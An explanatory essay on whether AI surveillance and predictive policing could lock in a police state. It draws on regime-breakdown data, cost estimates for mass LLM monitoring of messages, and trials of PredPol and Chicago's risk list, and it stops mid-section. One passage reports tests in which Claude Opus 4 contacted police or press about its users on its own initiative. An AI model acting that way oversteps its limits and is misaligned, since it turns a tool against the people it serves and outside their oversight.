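# Can AI surveillance and predictive policing create a police state that cannot be reversed?

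## What would make a police state irreversible

A police state is a state whose security services watch and punish citizens largely free of courts, elections and a free press. East Germany was one of the most thorough, yet its regime fell within months of the first mass protests. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees and an estimated 500,000 to two million informants in a country of about 16 million. These figures come from *The Digital Dictators* (2020), a CNAS essay by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. They imply roughly one employee or informant for every eight to 27 people.

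Much of that manpower went into listening, reading and filing. Artificial intelligence can now do a lot of this work, and some writers fear that a government using it could block the ways police states have ended until now. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex quotes a warning about this from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and admits his own worry that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". The two China scholars he interviewed, Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, were less sure. Roberts argued that people work out what the machines detect and change their habits, and the authorities then have to adapt.

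The debate conflates three tools that do different jobs. AI-based surveillance means using AI to identify people, link records about them, search what the state has collected or flag behaviour. London's Metropolitan Police, for example, parks vans whose cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In automated reporting, a system alerts an authority to a person no human had already decided to look at. Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used a platform that pools personal records and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, and acting on the forecast. In the 2010s, Chicago's police scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot, and visited some of those with high scores. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*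 (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) classes predictive policing as a form of AI surveillance, alongside face and voice recognition. The two overlap, but police can do either without the other, for example by forecasting from old crime reports without watching anyone new.

### Three grades of "irreversible"

Suppose a city council signs a ten-year contract for face-recognition cameras, and residents come to hate them. The next council can cancel the contract, but it will have to pay a penalty and quarrel with a police department that has built its investigations around the footage. Such a system is *hard to reverse*, meaning that ordinary politics can undo it, but the expense and conflict may deter officials from trying.

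The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and its subjects have no election, court or newspaper through which to remove it. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that ranks global problems for people choosing careers, says that totalitarian regimes have fallen in the past through war, resistance and failed successions. Resistance looks close to hopeless in North Korea, but outside force, a split among the rulers or a ruler's death could still end the regime. It is therefore *not reversible from within*, meaning that the people it rules cannot undo it. This label is a judgement about what people could do if they tried. It can be wrong, as it would have been for East Germany in the spring of 1989, when many observers would have applied it.

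A police state is permanent, or locked in, if it is very likely to last for centuries or longer, whatever anyone does. A long life is not quite enough, since a regime might survive for centuries by luck. This follows the definition given by Lukas Finnveden, lead author of *AGI and Lock-In*, who calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Formation Research, a group that studies the subject, quotes this definition but adopts a looser one that covers anything that stays stable for long enough, including the Great Wall of China. It names the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini as past lock-ins. Finnveden's definition is more useful because one that includes Nazi rule, which lasted 12 years, does not separate North Korea from a regime that would last a thousand years.

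No government has proved irreversible so far. According to 80,000 Hours, no oppressive regime has lasted more than about a century in unchanged form. The philosopher Toby Ord describes two ways a society might reach an irreversible state, which Formation Research also sets out. In an "enforced dystopia", a small group imposes a world that everyone else rejects. In an "undesired dystopia", hardly anyone wants the world they live in, but people find it almost impossible to coordinate to change it. A police state could be both if its ruling group enforced its will mainly by keeping opponents from finding each other.

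### How autocracies have ended

Whether AI could make a police state irreversible depends on how autocratic regimes have ended in the past. The fullest record begins with Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), which catalogues the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group supplies the leaders. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued after Islamists assassinated President Anwar Sadat, because another insider, Hosni Mubarak, replaced him. The fall of the shah of Iran in 1979 ended one autocratic regime and began another, because clerics took over. The catalogue includes mild dictatorships as well as police states, so its averages probably overstate the chance that people living under the harshest governments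 will see them end.

For someone living under surveillance, the duration of autocracy matters more than that of any one leader or regime, because a new dictator can take over the old one's police. Autocrats survived about seven years on average before someone ousted them. The median regime lasted 14 years, but only eight if the military ruled as an institution or if one man controlled policy and appointments (a "personalist" regime). An unbroken stretch of autocracy, which may contain several regimes, had a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on the data set. About 45% of leadership changes brought down the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

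Coups ended 35% of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2010, according to "Why Dictatorships Fall", a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018). Elections ended 26%, popular uprisings 17% and insurgencies 8%. Insiders ended another 8% by changing the basic rules, foreign powers ended 4%, and 2% ended along with the state itself. The election figure includes both votes that a ruling party expected to win but lost and votes that a dictatorship organised after agreeing to step down. Most negotiated exits are therefore counted as elections or rule changes. They are also the most likely to lead to democracy, as nearly three-quarters of the endings without coercion did, compared with fewer than one in five of the forced ones.

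The ways autocrats lose power have changed since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, counted individual leaders and found that coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but under a tenth in the decade to 2012. The share who left amid revolt tripled, from 4% to 12%. Of the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, CNAS attributes 19 to elections and 10 to protest. So autocracies now fall mainly in ways that need large numbers of ordinary people, and these are the ways mass surveillance affects most directly. Blocking revolts also matters more for democracy than blocking coups, since democracy followed 45% of the revolts that toppled a leader and 10% of the successful coups.

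A dictator's death seldom changes much, though people under a police state may hope it will. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined all 79 cases of autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of them, the regime was still intact through the following year, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. They reported in Good Authority that coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a leader died, compared with 32% when leaders left in other ways. The stability also held over five years. One-man regimes are less stable when a leader dies, but in an interview with Meduza, *A very grim portrait* (2023), Frantz still put their survival rate at about 80%.

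Entrenchment, the process by which a government or surveillance system becomes harder to remove the longer it lasts, can also happen without AI surveillance. It shows up clearly among leaders who have held power for 20 years or more. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) reports that after the Cold War, 31% of these leaders died in office, while revolts removed 24% and coups only 10%. Drawing on the work of political scientist Milan Svolik, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that a ruler who has survived that long has already defeated or bought off the insiders who might have moved against him.

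Dictatorships seem to be lasting longer. The typical one ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 since, and Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright connect the change with digital tools. The timing fits, but there are other possible explanations. Military regimes, which tend to be brief, fell from 38% of autocracies during the Cold War to under 10% by the mid-2010s, and that alone would raise the average, although the spread of equally brief personalist regimes pulls the other way. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, since 1789. Their breakdowns came in waves. Only 1% to 5% of regimes collapsed in any year between 1880 and the First World War, but the figure approached 20% just after the war. The period since 1995 has also been quiet, but earlier quiet periods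 were followed by new waves of breakdowns.

### The argument in six premises

The case for an irreversible police state says that AI would shut these exits one after another. It needs six premises.

1. The state can watch everyone cheaply. Security services in dictatorships have concentrated on officers, officials and other elites, and Geddes and her co-authors note that spying on ordinary people cost more than many regimes could afford. Cheap watching would bear hardest on insurgency, which depends on places to hide. It would also supply the information that the next two premises require.

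2. The state can find threats before they act. This would close the coup, which needs only a handful of officers and is usually over in a day or two, so that a government has to catch the plotters while they are still talking. It would also remove the organisers of a protest or an opposition campaign.

3. Fear of identification stops others from joining. An uprising fails if people stay at home. An election victory over a dictatorship needs more people still, usually close to half the adult population, though voting costs each of them much less than marching does.

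4. The state no longer needs people who might refuse. Many uprisings have succeeded at the moment when soldiers or police would not defend the ruler. Machines that did their work would close that exit, and with it much of the pressure that makes insiders negotiate. They would make a coup harder as well, if the would-be plotters no longer commanded the weapons.

5. The regime outlasts its leader and its rivals. This would deal with failed successions, foreign invasion and the break-up of the state.

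6. Laws or successors cannot undo the system. Here the claim concerns the surveillance apparatus and not the rulers. A new government might win an election or negotiate its way into office and find that it could not dismantle what it had inherited, or did not want to.

A rough calculation shows how much longer a regime would last if some of the ways it could fall were blocked. A median life of 14 years corresponds to a constant risk of falling of just under 5% a year. If each way of falling contributes to that risk in proportion to its share of past endings, and blocking one does not affect the others, the new median life is 14 years divided by the share of past endings that happened in ways that are still possible.

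| Exits closed | Share of past endings still possible | Median life of a regime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 years |
| Uprising | 83% | 17 years |
| Uprising, coup and insurgency | 40% | 35 years |
| All except foreign force and the end of the state | 6% | about 230 years |

The assumptions are crude, and they err in both directions. Opponents pick the method with the best chance of success; coup attempts, for instance, are rarer where opposition parties may contest elections. If one way of removing a regime is blocked, some people will try another, which would make the true figures lower. But a tool that stops protests probably hampers plotters too, and regimes that survive their early years become harder to remove, which would make the true figures higher. By the table's rough estimates, ending popular uprisings altogether, which is what discussions of surveillance usually have in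 mind, would add only three years to the median regime. The median reaches centuries only when nearly every way of removing a regime is blocked at once, and even at a median of 230 years, about a quarter of such regimes would fall within their first century.

How hard a police state is to reverse therefore depends on which premises hold together. Where courts and elections still work, a surveillance system that laws struggle to undo is hard to reverse, but not irreversible. If a state can watch everyone, find its opponents early and frighten the rest, its people may be unable to organise, but the government still relies on soldiers and police who come from the same population and may change their minds. If it no longer needs them, the regime cannot be reversed from within. It becomes permanent only if it can also survive its leader's death, disputes over succession and every foreign rival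 for centuries.

A police state could also last a very long time without a durable regime. Each government might fall after a decade or two, as is usual, and each successor might keep the cameras, the files and the people who know how to use them. More than half of the autocratic breakdowns since 1946 led to another autocracy, so a surveillance system that no successor would dismantle could outlast many governments.

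## Whether AI removes the labour cost of watching everyone

In its last years the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the Stasi Records Archive. Together, that is one for every 57 East Germans. CNAS's figures imply a much denser network because they use far higher estimates of informer numbers, but the lower count seems better founded. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) also reports 189,000 informers, citing a study by a Stasi historian that raised an earlier estimate of 174,000. The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 people. The Soviet KGB had one for every 595, according to Jedlitschka (2012) in *The Lives of Others*.

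Even this many people could not read everything the Stasi could collect. In October 1989 it had 2,192 officers in mail control, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. They worked in closed-off rooms at the sorting offices, picked out letters by address, handwriting or appearance, steamed them open and tried to return them to the post within 12 hours. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one evaluator got through about 800 letters a day. Arno Polzin, who wrote the chapter on mail and telephone control in the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, doubts that anyone could keep this up, because handwriting varied and the list of things to look for kept growing. In the 1980s the Leipzig office had machines that could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift. With the same capacity at all 15 regional offices, the Stasi could have opened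 at most 15,000 letters a shift in a country of 16 million people, and Polzin notes that it lacked the staff even for that.

The Stasi had the same problem with telephones. By the late 1980s it could listen to at most 4,000 domestic calls at once, but it had far too few people to evaluate them. Officers also had to choose a person or a number before they could tap anything.

Computers at first widened the gap between what a state could collect and what it could read. The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that when Edward Snowden exposed the mass data collection of America's National Security Agency in 2013, the agency struggled to show Congress any successes. Its best example was finding a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball, who worked on the Snowden stories, thinks the agency had more data than it could handle.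 The first premise, that a state can watch everyone cheaply, therefore depends mainly on whether AI can read what the state collects.

### From a camera to an alert

Suppose a woman walks down a shopping street past a police camera. The camera records her, and her phone, her car and the metro ticket gate record her in other ways. This kind of recording is already widespread. Valentin Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million, one for every two people. There is no official total, as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute notes in *The Party's AI* (2025), but outside estimates generally run to hundreds of millions.

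The next step is to find out who she is. Software locates the face in the image, crops and straightens it, and passes it to a neural network that converts it into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person, until two pictures of the same face give vectors that point in nearly the same direction and pictures of different people do not. To compare the woman's vector *a* with the vector *b* of a stored photograph, a typical system computes the cosine of the angle between them:

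cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the faces are. If it exceeds the operator's threshold, the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold flags more innocent people (false positives) but misses fewer real targets (false negatives). False matches also increase with the length of the watch list. If two strangers' faces match by mistake with probability *f*, comparing *M* passers-by with *N* listed faces produces about *f* × *M* × *N* false matches. With an error rate of one in a million, 100,000 passers-by and 10,000 listed faces, the police get about 1,000 false matches.

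A name is more useful to the police once they can attach other records to it. Software links records by finding identifiers that appear in several databases, such as a phone number or a licence plate. Where nothing matches exactly, it estimates whether two similar entries belong to the same person. According to Ball, someone who uses an anonymous X account just once to log in to a delivery service may have tied it to their real name and perhaps their home address.

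Until recently, an officer looking for a particular woman in old footage needed a time and a place, or had to watch hours of video. Newer systems can convert video frames and written phrases into vectors so that a picture of a woman in a green hoodie lands close to the words "woman in a green hoodie". Weber writes that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras using a description like this.

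Alerts remove even the need to search. An officer sets a rule, and the system sends a notice whenever incoming data match it. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, ordered a platform that had to detect crowds as they gathered and trigger an alarm. ASPI, which found the procurement document, notes that it did not specify which gatherings would count. With alerts, no one has to pick a target before the watching starts, which is the largest change from the Stasi's telephone taps.

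### The price of reading a million people's messages

A rough calculation shows how much labour a language model could replace. It assumes that the government can already obtain the text, because the messages are unencrypted or the company that carries them cooperates.

WhatsApp reported about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, or roughly 50 for each of its two billion users. Doubling that to allow for other services gives 100 messages per person per day. At 15 words each, that is 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to price text. The model would also read instructions of, say, 1,000 tokens for each person and write a 50-token verdict. In 2025 Google charged 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. Comparable performance has since become cheaper, so these prices are more likely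 to overstate the cost than understate it.

For the human readers, the calculation assumes 240 words a minute for eight hours without a break, at a wage of $100 a day.

| One million people, one day | Language model | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to read | 3 billion tokens, with instructions | 1.5 billion words |
| Staff needed for reading | None | About 13,000 |
| Cost | About $320 | About $1.3 million |

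The model is about 4,000 times cheaper than human readers. Even if it cost 30 times as much, it would still be more than 100 times cheaper, so the assumptions would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. For a country the size of East Germany, the model would cost about $5,000 a day, while the same work would take about 208,000 human readers, more than twice the Stasi's full-time staff. For China's 1.4 billion people, the model would cost about $450,000 a day.

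Monitoring speech costs more, though still little by a government's standards. OpenAI charged 0.6 cents a minute for transcription in 2023. At that price, a government could transcribe 4,000 telephone lines around the clock, as many as the Stasi could tap at once, for about $35,000 a day. Having AI read the transcripts would add little more than $100 a day.

If a model of this kind examined one frame of video a second, at about 260 tokens a frame, each camera would cost a little over $2 a day. That is affordable for a station or a square, but 700 million cameras would cost about $1.6 billion a day. Governments can avoid most of this cost by using small, specialised programs to look for faces, plates or crowds, and the larger model only to search or interpret what they find. Weber describes China's cameras and drones as working in roughly this way, with limited software on the device and more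 powerful systems in the city's data centre.

So AI removes the labour cost of monitoring the text and speech a government can get hold of, but it does this for video only if the government knows roughly what it is looking for.

### What governments have deployed

Pudong's "City Brain", launched in 2018, tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste-disposal violations, and by 2021 it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. Towns and neighbourhoods run their own platforms beneath it and can send it alarms. Much of this is ordinary city management, but the police use the same equipment. A police newspaper cited by ASPI reported that a similar system in Hangzhou matched a man in the street to a known fugitive in 2020, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

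Language models are a more recent addition. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had connected DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features to help deploy officers. ASPI thinks generative AI is still at an early stage in these systems. It also warns that some of the advertised abilities may be marketing, since officials and vendors both gain from exaggerating.

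Automated reading of text is more advanced, because Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells a system that checks group chats and internal announcements on workplace platforms for banned content and gives users risk scores. But Chinese companies were still advertising for human reviewers in 2025. ASPI found that they need people to interpret satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive, and to review material in Uyghur and Tibetan. Automated reading therefore seems to work worst in these two languages, whose speakers are among the people the Chinese state watches most closely.

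China also sells such tools abroad, and CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) warns of the effects on civic life in the countries that buy them. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) summarises a study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, which found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on face recognition and car tracking, mostly from Chinese suppliers. The true sum must be higher, because the researchers found no figures for two countries and only incomplete figures for the other nine. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. Spending per person was roughly $2 in Nigeria and $360 in Mauritius, so national totals are a poor guide to how closely a government can watch its people.

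Buying a system also does not mean that it works. Nigeria ordered a security network with cameras from the Chinese company ZTE in 2010 for $470 million, and Fortune (2016) found six years later that it had achieved almost nothing. allAfrica's *Reps Probe $460m Abuja CCTV Project Funded By China Loan* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Nigerian lawmakers complained that cameras in the capital, Abuja, bought for $460 million, were not working although the country was still repaying the loan. The sums are so close that this one failed project may account for much of Nigeria's total in the African study. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 countries. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study, adds that the footage had led to few prosecutions. For governments like these,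 the obstacle is still the price and upkeep of equipment. At the rates calculated above, a language model could read the messages of everyone in Mauritius for about $150,000 a year, a tiny fraction of what the government spent on cameras and plate readers.

US federal agencies avoid much of the cost of capturing personal data by buying it from data brokers. The brokers sell locations, contacts and habits that phone apps and websites collect for advertising. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location records from a phone company. Agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not cover data that anyone can buy. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged that intelligence agencies buy such data and that it includes sensitive information about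 nearly everyone.

AI makes this purchased data more useful by linking it to government files. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, Gideon Epstein (2026) writes that the companies Palantir and Babel Street combine public and private records for federal agencies and search them for patterns. His employer, the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, campaigns against these programmes, but some of the details come from press investigations. The news site 404 Media found that ELITE, an app Palantir built for the immigration agency ICE, maps possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Local police add data, including records from Flock's network of licence-plate cameras.

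### When the company reports its users

In all these cases, the state or its contractor does the watching. An AI company could also watch its own users and report what it finds to the government. This would cost the government even less, because the company already has the text in readable form and pays to process it.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that if its software detects that a user may be planning to harm someone else, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. It said at the time that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

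A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 called that threshold into question. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content. Its staff had considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent plan. After Canadian ministers criticised the company, it said it had loosened its criteria for referrals.

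A model might also report someone without any such procedure. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 had access to a computer, instructions to take initiative, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It frequently acted on its own, sometimes by emailing the police or the press. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that language models could easily become informers.

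The law already requires companies to report some illegal activity. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to a national clearing house, although federal law does not require them to search for it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go much further, requiring providers to report users who use the service for illegal activities, which in China can include political speech.

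Some proposals would extend such duties to private messages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to look for child abuse images and attempts to groom children. For encrypted services, this would in practice have meant checking messages on the user's own phone before encryption. The member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version in November 2025, but still allowed companies to continue scanning voluntarily. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives the regulator a similar power to demand scanning, but ministers have said that the regulator will not use it until the technology can scan messages without undermining privacy.

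Supporters of reporting can point to people who tell only a chatbot about a planned attack. Many American states require therapists to act when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person, and a company that has read such a threat is in a comparable position. Human review and a requirement that the danger be imminent also limit the number of reports.

Opponents reply that a therapist knows the patient, whereas a reviewer has only a few pages of text that might be fiction, a joke or something written on a bad night. People who fear a visit from the police may stop asking for help. The objection most relevant to police states is that once a company has software that scans every conversation and a channel to the police, a government can add new offences by changing the law, with little change to the software. Baidu, the Chinese search company, has reported cooperating with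 the police in more than 100 criminal cases that arose from its content checks. ASPI notes that these tools focus on fraud and cybercrime, but that the same route could be used for other kinds of enforcement.

If companies only occasionally refer imminent threats to the government, and a person checks each referral, the government learns little more about its opponents. But a general duty to scan and report would make companies read nearly every message for the government at their own expense, a level of coverage the Stasi's mail officers could not provide.

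### What still takes people

Epstein argues that, with automation, the government is no longer limited by the number of people it employs. This is largely true of the reading, but much less so of the work that follows. If the model in the calculation above wrongly flags one person in 1,000 each day, it produces 1,000 false alerts a day among a million people. If an officer spends half an hour on each alert, checking them all takes 63 officers and costs about $6,300, roughly 20 times as much as the reading. Visiting each flagged person at home would take far longer.

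A government can save money by not checking whether the system has flagged the right people. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow the regional platform even when early versions misclassified people. But officers still have to find, question and guard the harmless people they detain, so the government shifts labour from checking to detention instead of saving it.

Poor data adds to the work. ICE uses an app that gives addresses a confidence score, but someone still has to go to the address to find out whether it is right. Records bought from brokers may be out of date or belong to a person with a similar name, and linking them to other files can spread the mistake.

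Agencies also fail to share their data. Chinese cities and provinces bought their systems from different firms, and Weber reports that police software often does not work with the software other services use in the same city. After about 15 years of effort, the authorities have linked data across two groups of provinces and cities, around Beijing and Shanghai, which together contain about a fifth of China's population. Information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials, each of whom may have reasons to alter it.

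Some of this separation is deliberate. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whose work Weber discusses, argues that the Chinese Communist Party maintains several rival security agencies so that it need not rely on any one of them. Pei also argues that millions of informers matter more to the party's survival than cameras or AI do. Weber replies that cameras and AI now give the leaders a separate stream of information that local officials cannot easily distort. But someone still has to run the command centre. If a ruler merges the rival agencies' files to save labour, whoever controls the merged system can see information on everyone, including the ruler's own allies.

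## How predictive policing works and how it can confirm its own errors

Even when a government can watch people cheaply, its officers can visit only a few of them each day. Police departments buy prediction software to help choose which streets to patrol and which people to visit. Most of these programs are older and simpler than the AI described so far. The best-known program for predicting where crime will happen uses a formula from earthquake research, and Chicago's first risk score for people used only two counts from arrest records.

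### Forecasting places

Burglars often return to a house or street they have robbed before, so the risk there rises for a while after each burglary. Earthquakes produce aftershocks in a similar pattern, and Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted a seismologists' model to crime. They divided police districts into boxes 150 metres square and estimated the crime rate in each. The model is "self-exciting", meaning that every event temporarily raises the chance of another:

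λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here λ(*t*) is the expected number of crimes per day in a box at time *t*. The background rate, μ, is high in boxes that had a lot of crime over the past year. The sum covers all earlier crimes in the box, at times *tᵢ*. Each one immediately adds θω to the rate, and this increase then fades at a speed set by ω. One crime directly triggers θ further crimes on average, so a run of aftershocks dies out if θ is below 1.

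Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary triples the rate to 0.03. After a week the rate is down to about 0.02, and after a month it is almost back to 0.01.

Police records do not show which crimes are aftershocks, so the program has to estimate this. It starts with a guess at the three parameters and calculates the probability that each crime triggered each later one. It then uses these probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats until the values settle. Every day it ranks the boxes and gives officers a map of the top 20, which they patrol when they have time. Two of the paper's authors co-founded PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, to sell the method.

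PredPol's program used only the type, time and place of recorded crimes. Other systems also use features of the surroundings. Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, compares crime with land use, and its findings can lead to responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). A housing organisation used the findings to decide which lots to build on first.

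### Scoring people

Chicago's police began using their Strategic Subjects List in March 2013. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version. For each person with an arrest record, the model counted how many people arrested alongside them had later died by homicide. It also counted indirect links, where someone arrested with the person had also been arrested with a later victim. It covered five years and gave recent links more weight. The estimated risk rose faster than the number of links, and for some people it reached thousands of times that of the general public, so the designers capped the score at 500.

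The score estimated a person's chance of being killed, not of killing anyone. Police staff reviewed the results and put 426 people on the list, and the department treated them as "persons of interest". It told district commanders to act but gave them little guidance on how. Some sent officers to people's homes, while others told officers to make contact if they saw someone on the list. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, was on the list. He found out when an officer came to warn him against committing further crimes, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Only one of the 22 districts sent letters explaining the risk and brought along someone who could offer help.

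### How well the forecasts worked

Mohler and colleagues ran their trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the program and a police analyst separately made maps of boxes, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. The trial produced 510 usable days across the three divisions.

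To compare accuracy without the effect of patrols, the researchers also checked each map on days when officers did not have it. In the Southwest division, the program's boxes contained only 4.7% of the targeted crimes, though that was more than the analyst's 2.1% and the roughly 1% that boxes placed at random would have contained.

The evidence that the program reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues report a 7.4% reduction at average patrol levels when officers used the program's maps, based on a comparison of days with more and less patrol time in the boxes marked on them. But officers patrolled the boxes only when they were free, and they have less free time on days with a lot of crime, so some of the association could have arisen even if the patrols deterred nobody. The randomised comparison of the program's maps with the analyst's shows almost no difference. The trial's counts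 work out at 5.6 crimes a day in the Foothill division with either map, and in North Hollywood at 8.7 with the program's and 8.9 with the analyst's. A later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), acknowledges that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the program cut crime more than the analysts did.

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried a different model in 2012. They estimated the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the coming month, using past crimes, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. Three districts received maps of the squares where the chance was at least 40%, and three similar districts sent patrols to places with recent clusters of crime. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (RAND, 2014) found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups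 over the seven-month trial.

With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The police also did not follow the plan. They never held the monthly strategy meetings, and the hours officers worked on the project fell by more than 60%. In the first four months, when officers were working hardest, two of the three districts using forecasts had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts. The third, under another commander, had no significant change. Police effort and tactics may therefore have mattered more than the forecasts, although RAND could not establish why crime fell. The districts using forecasts spent an estimated 6% to 10% less than the comparison districts.

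In Chicago, Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the following year, the listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. Their odds of arrest for a shooting were 2.9 times as high, but this figure is based on only nine arrests. The list included three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects, although its scores estimated who might become a victim.

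Fortune reported that John Hollywood, one of the researchers, blamed the failure more on how Chicago ran the programme than on the idea of prediction. More than two-thirds of the presentations the team observed at police management meetings did not mention the list, which gives his view some support. The designers also said that a later version was much better, and that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months, though this means that about seven in ten were not.

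The Markup, an American news site, checked 23,631 forecasts that Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. It excluded forecasts for areas that officers had visited, so that deterrence could not explain a miss. Fewer than 0.5% of the forecasts matched a reported crime of the right type, in the right place and during the right shift. This figure makes the program look worse than it was, because the program issued 80 forecasts a day and Plainfield had only about one such crime a day. Even if it had predicted every crime once, only about 1.4% of its forecasts would have been right. A fairer measure is the share of crimes it predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). The Markup judged this slightly better than picking locations at random.

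Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year, and its officials say they never used the forecasts to direct patrols. Several cities have since dropped such tools, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Another company, SoundThinking, took over Geolitica's customers and engineers but said it had not bought the forecasting code. For ordinary crime, then, these programs seem to offer the police little more than a map of recent incidents would.

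### What police use now

Newer American systems flag behaviour that is not itself a crime. In 2025 the Associated Press revealed that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search its licence-plate camera records for suspicious driving patterns. Officers then pull over the vehicles it flags. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes similar stops by Border Patrol and police in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. In September 2025, an officer who claimed to be from the FBI stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and told her the system had flagged her driving pattern.

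404 Media reported in September 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security also has "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams", which use people's financial activity to choose whom to stop and search. Immigration officers use the ELITE app to help decide where to carry out raids. One officer testified in Oregon that he did not know what data the lead that prompted a raid was based on.

PredPol's maps sent officers to a street, where they still needed a reason to stop someone. With the newer systems, the forecast is the reason for the stop. Laperruque calls this "synthetic suspicion". He adds that officers often hid the software's role, so drivers discovered the true reason only through their own inquiries or in court. A judge who does not know that software prompted a stop cannot ask how often the software is wrong.

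Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that at least 33 British police forces had used prediction tools, 32 of them to forecast where crime would happen and 11 to assess individuals. Two months later, the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official records could help predict which convicted people would go on to kill. The ministry said the project was only for research. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for a map, due by 2030, that would forecast where crime was likely in England and Wales. The European Union, by contrast, bans some predictions about individuals.

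### How a forecast can create its own evidence

Crime records show what victims reported and what officers found, and officers find things only where they go. If a program uses these records to decide where officers go next, an early error can grow.

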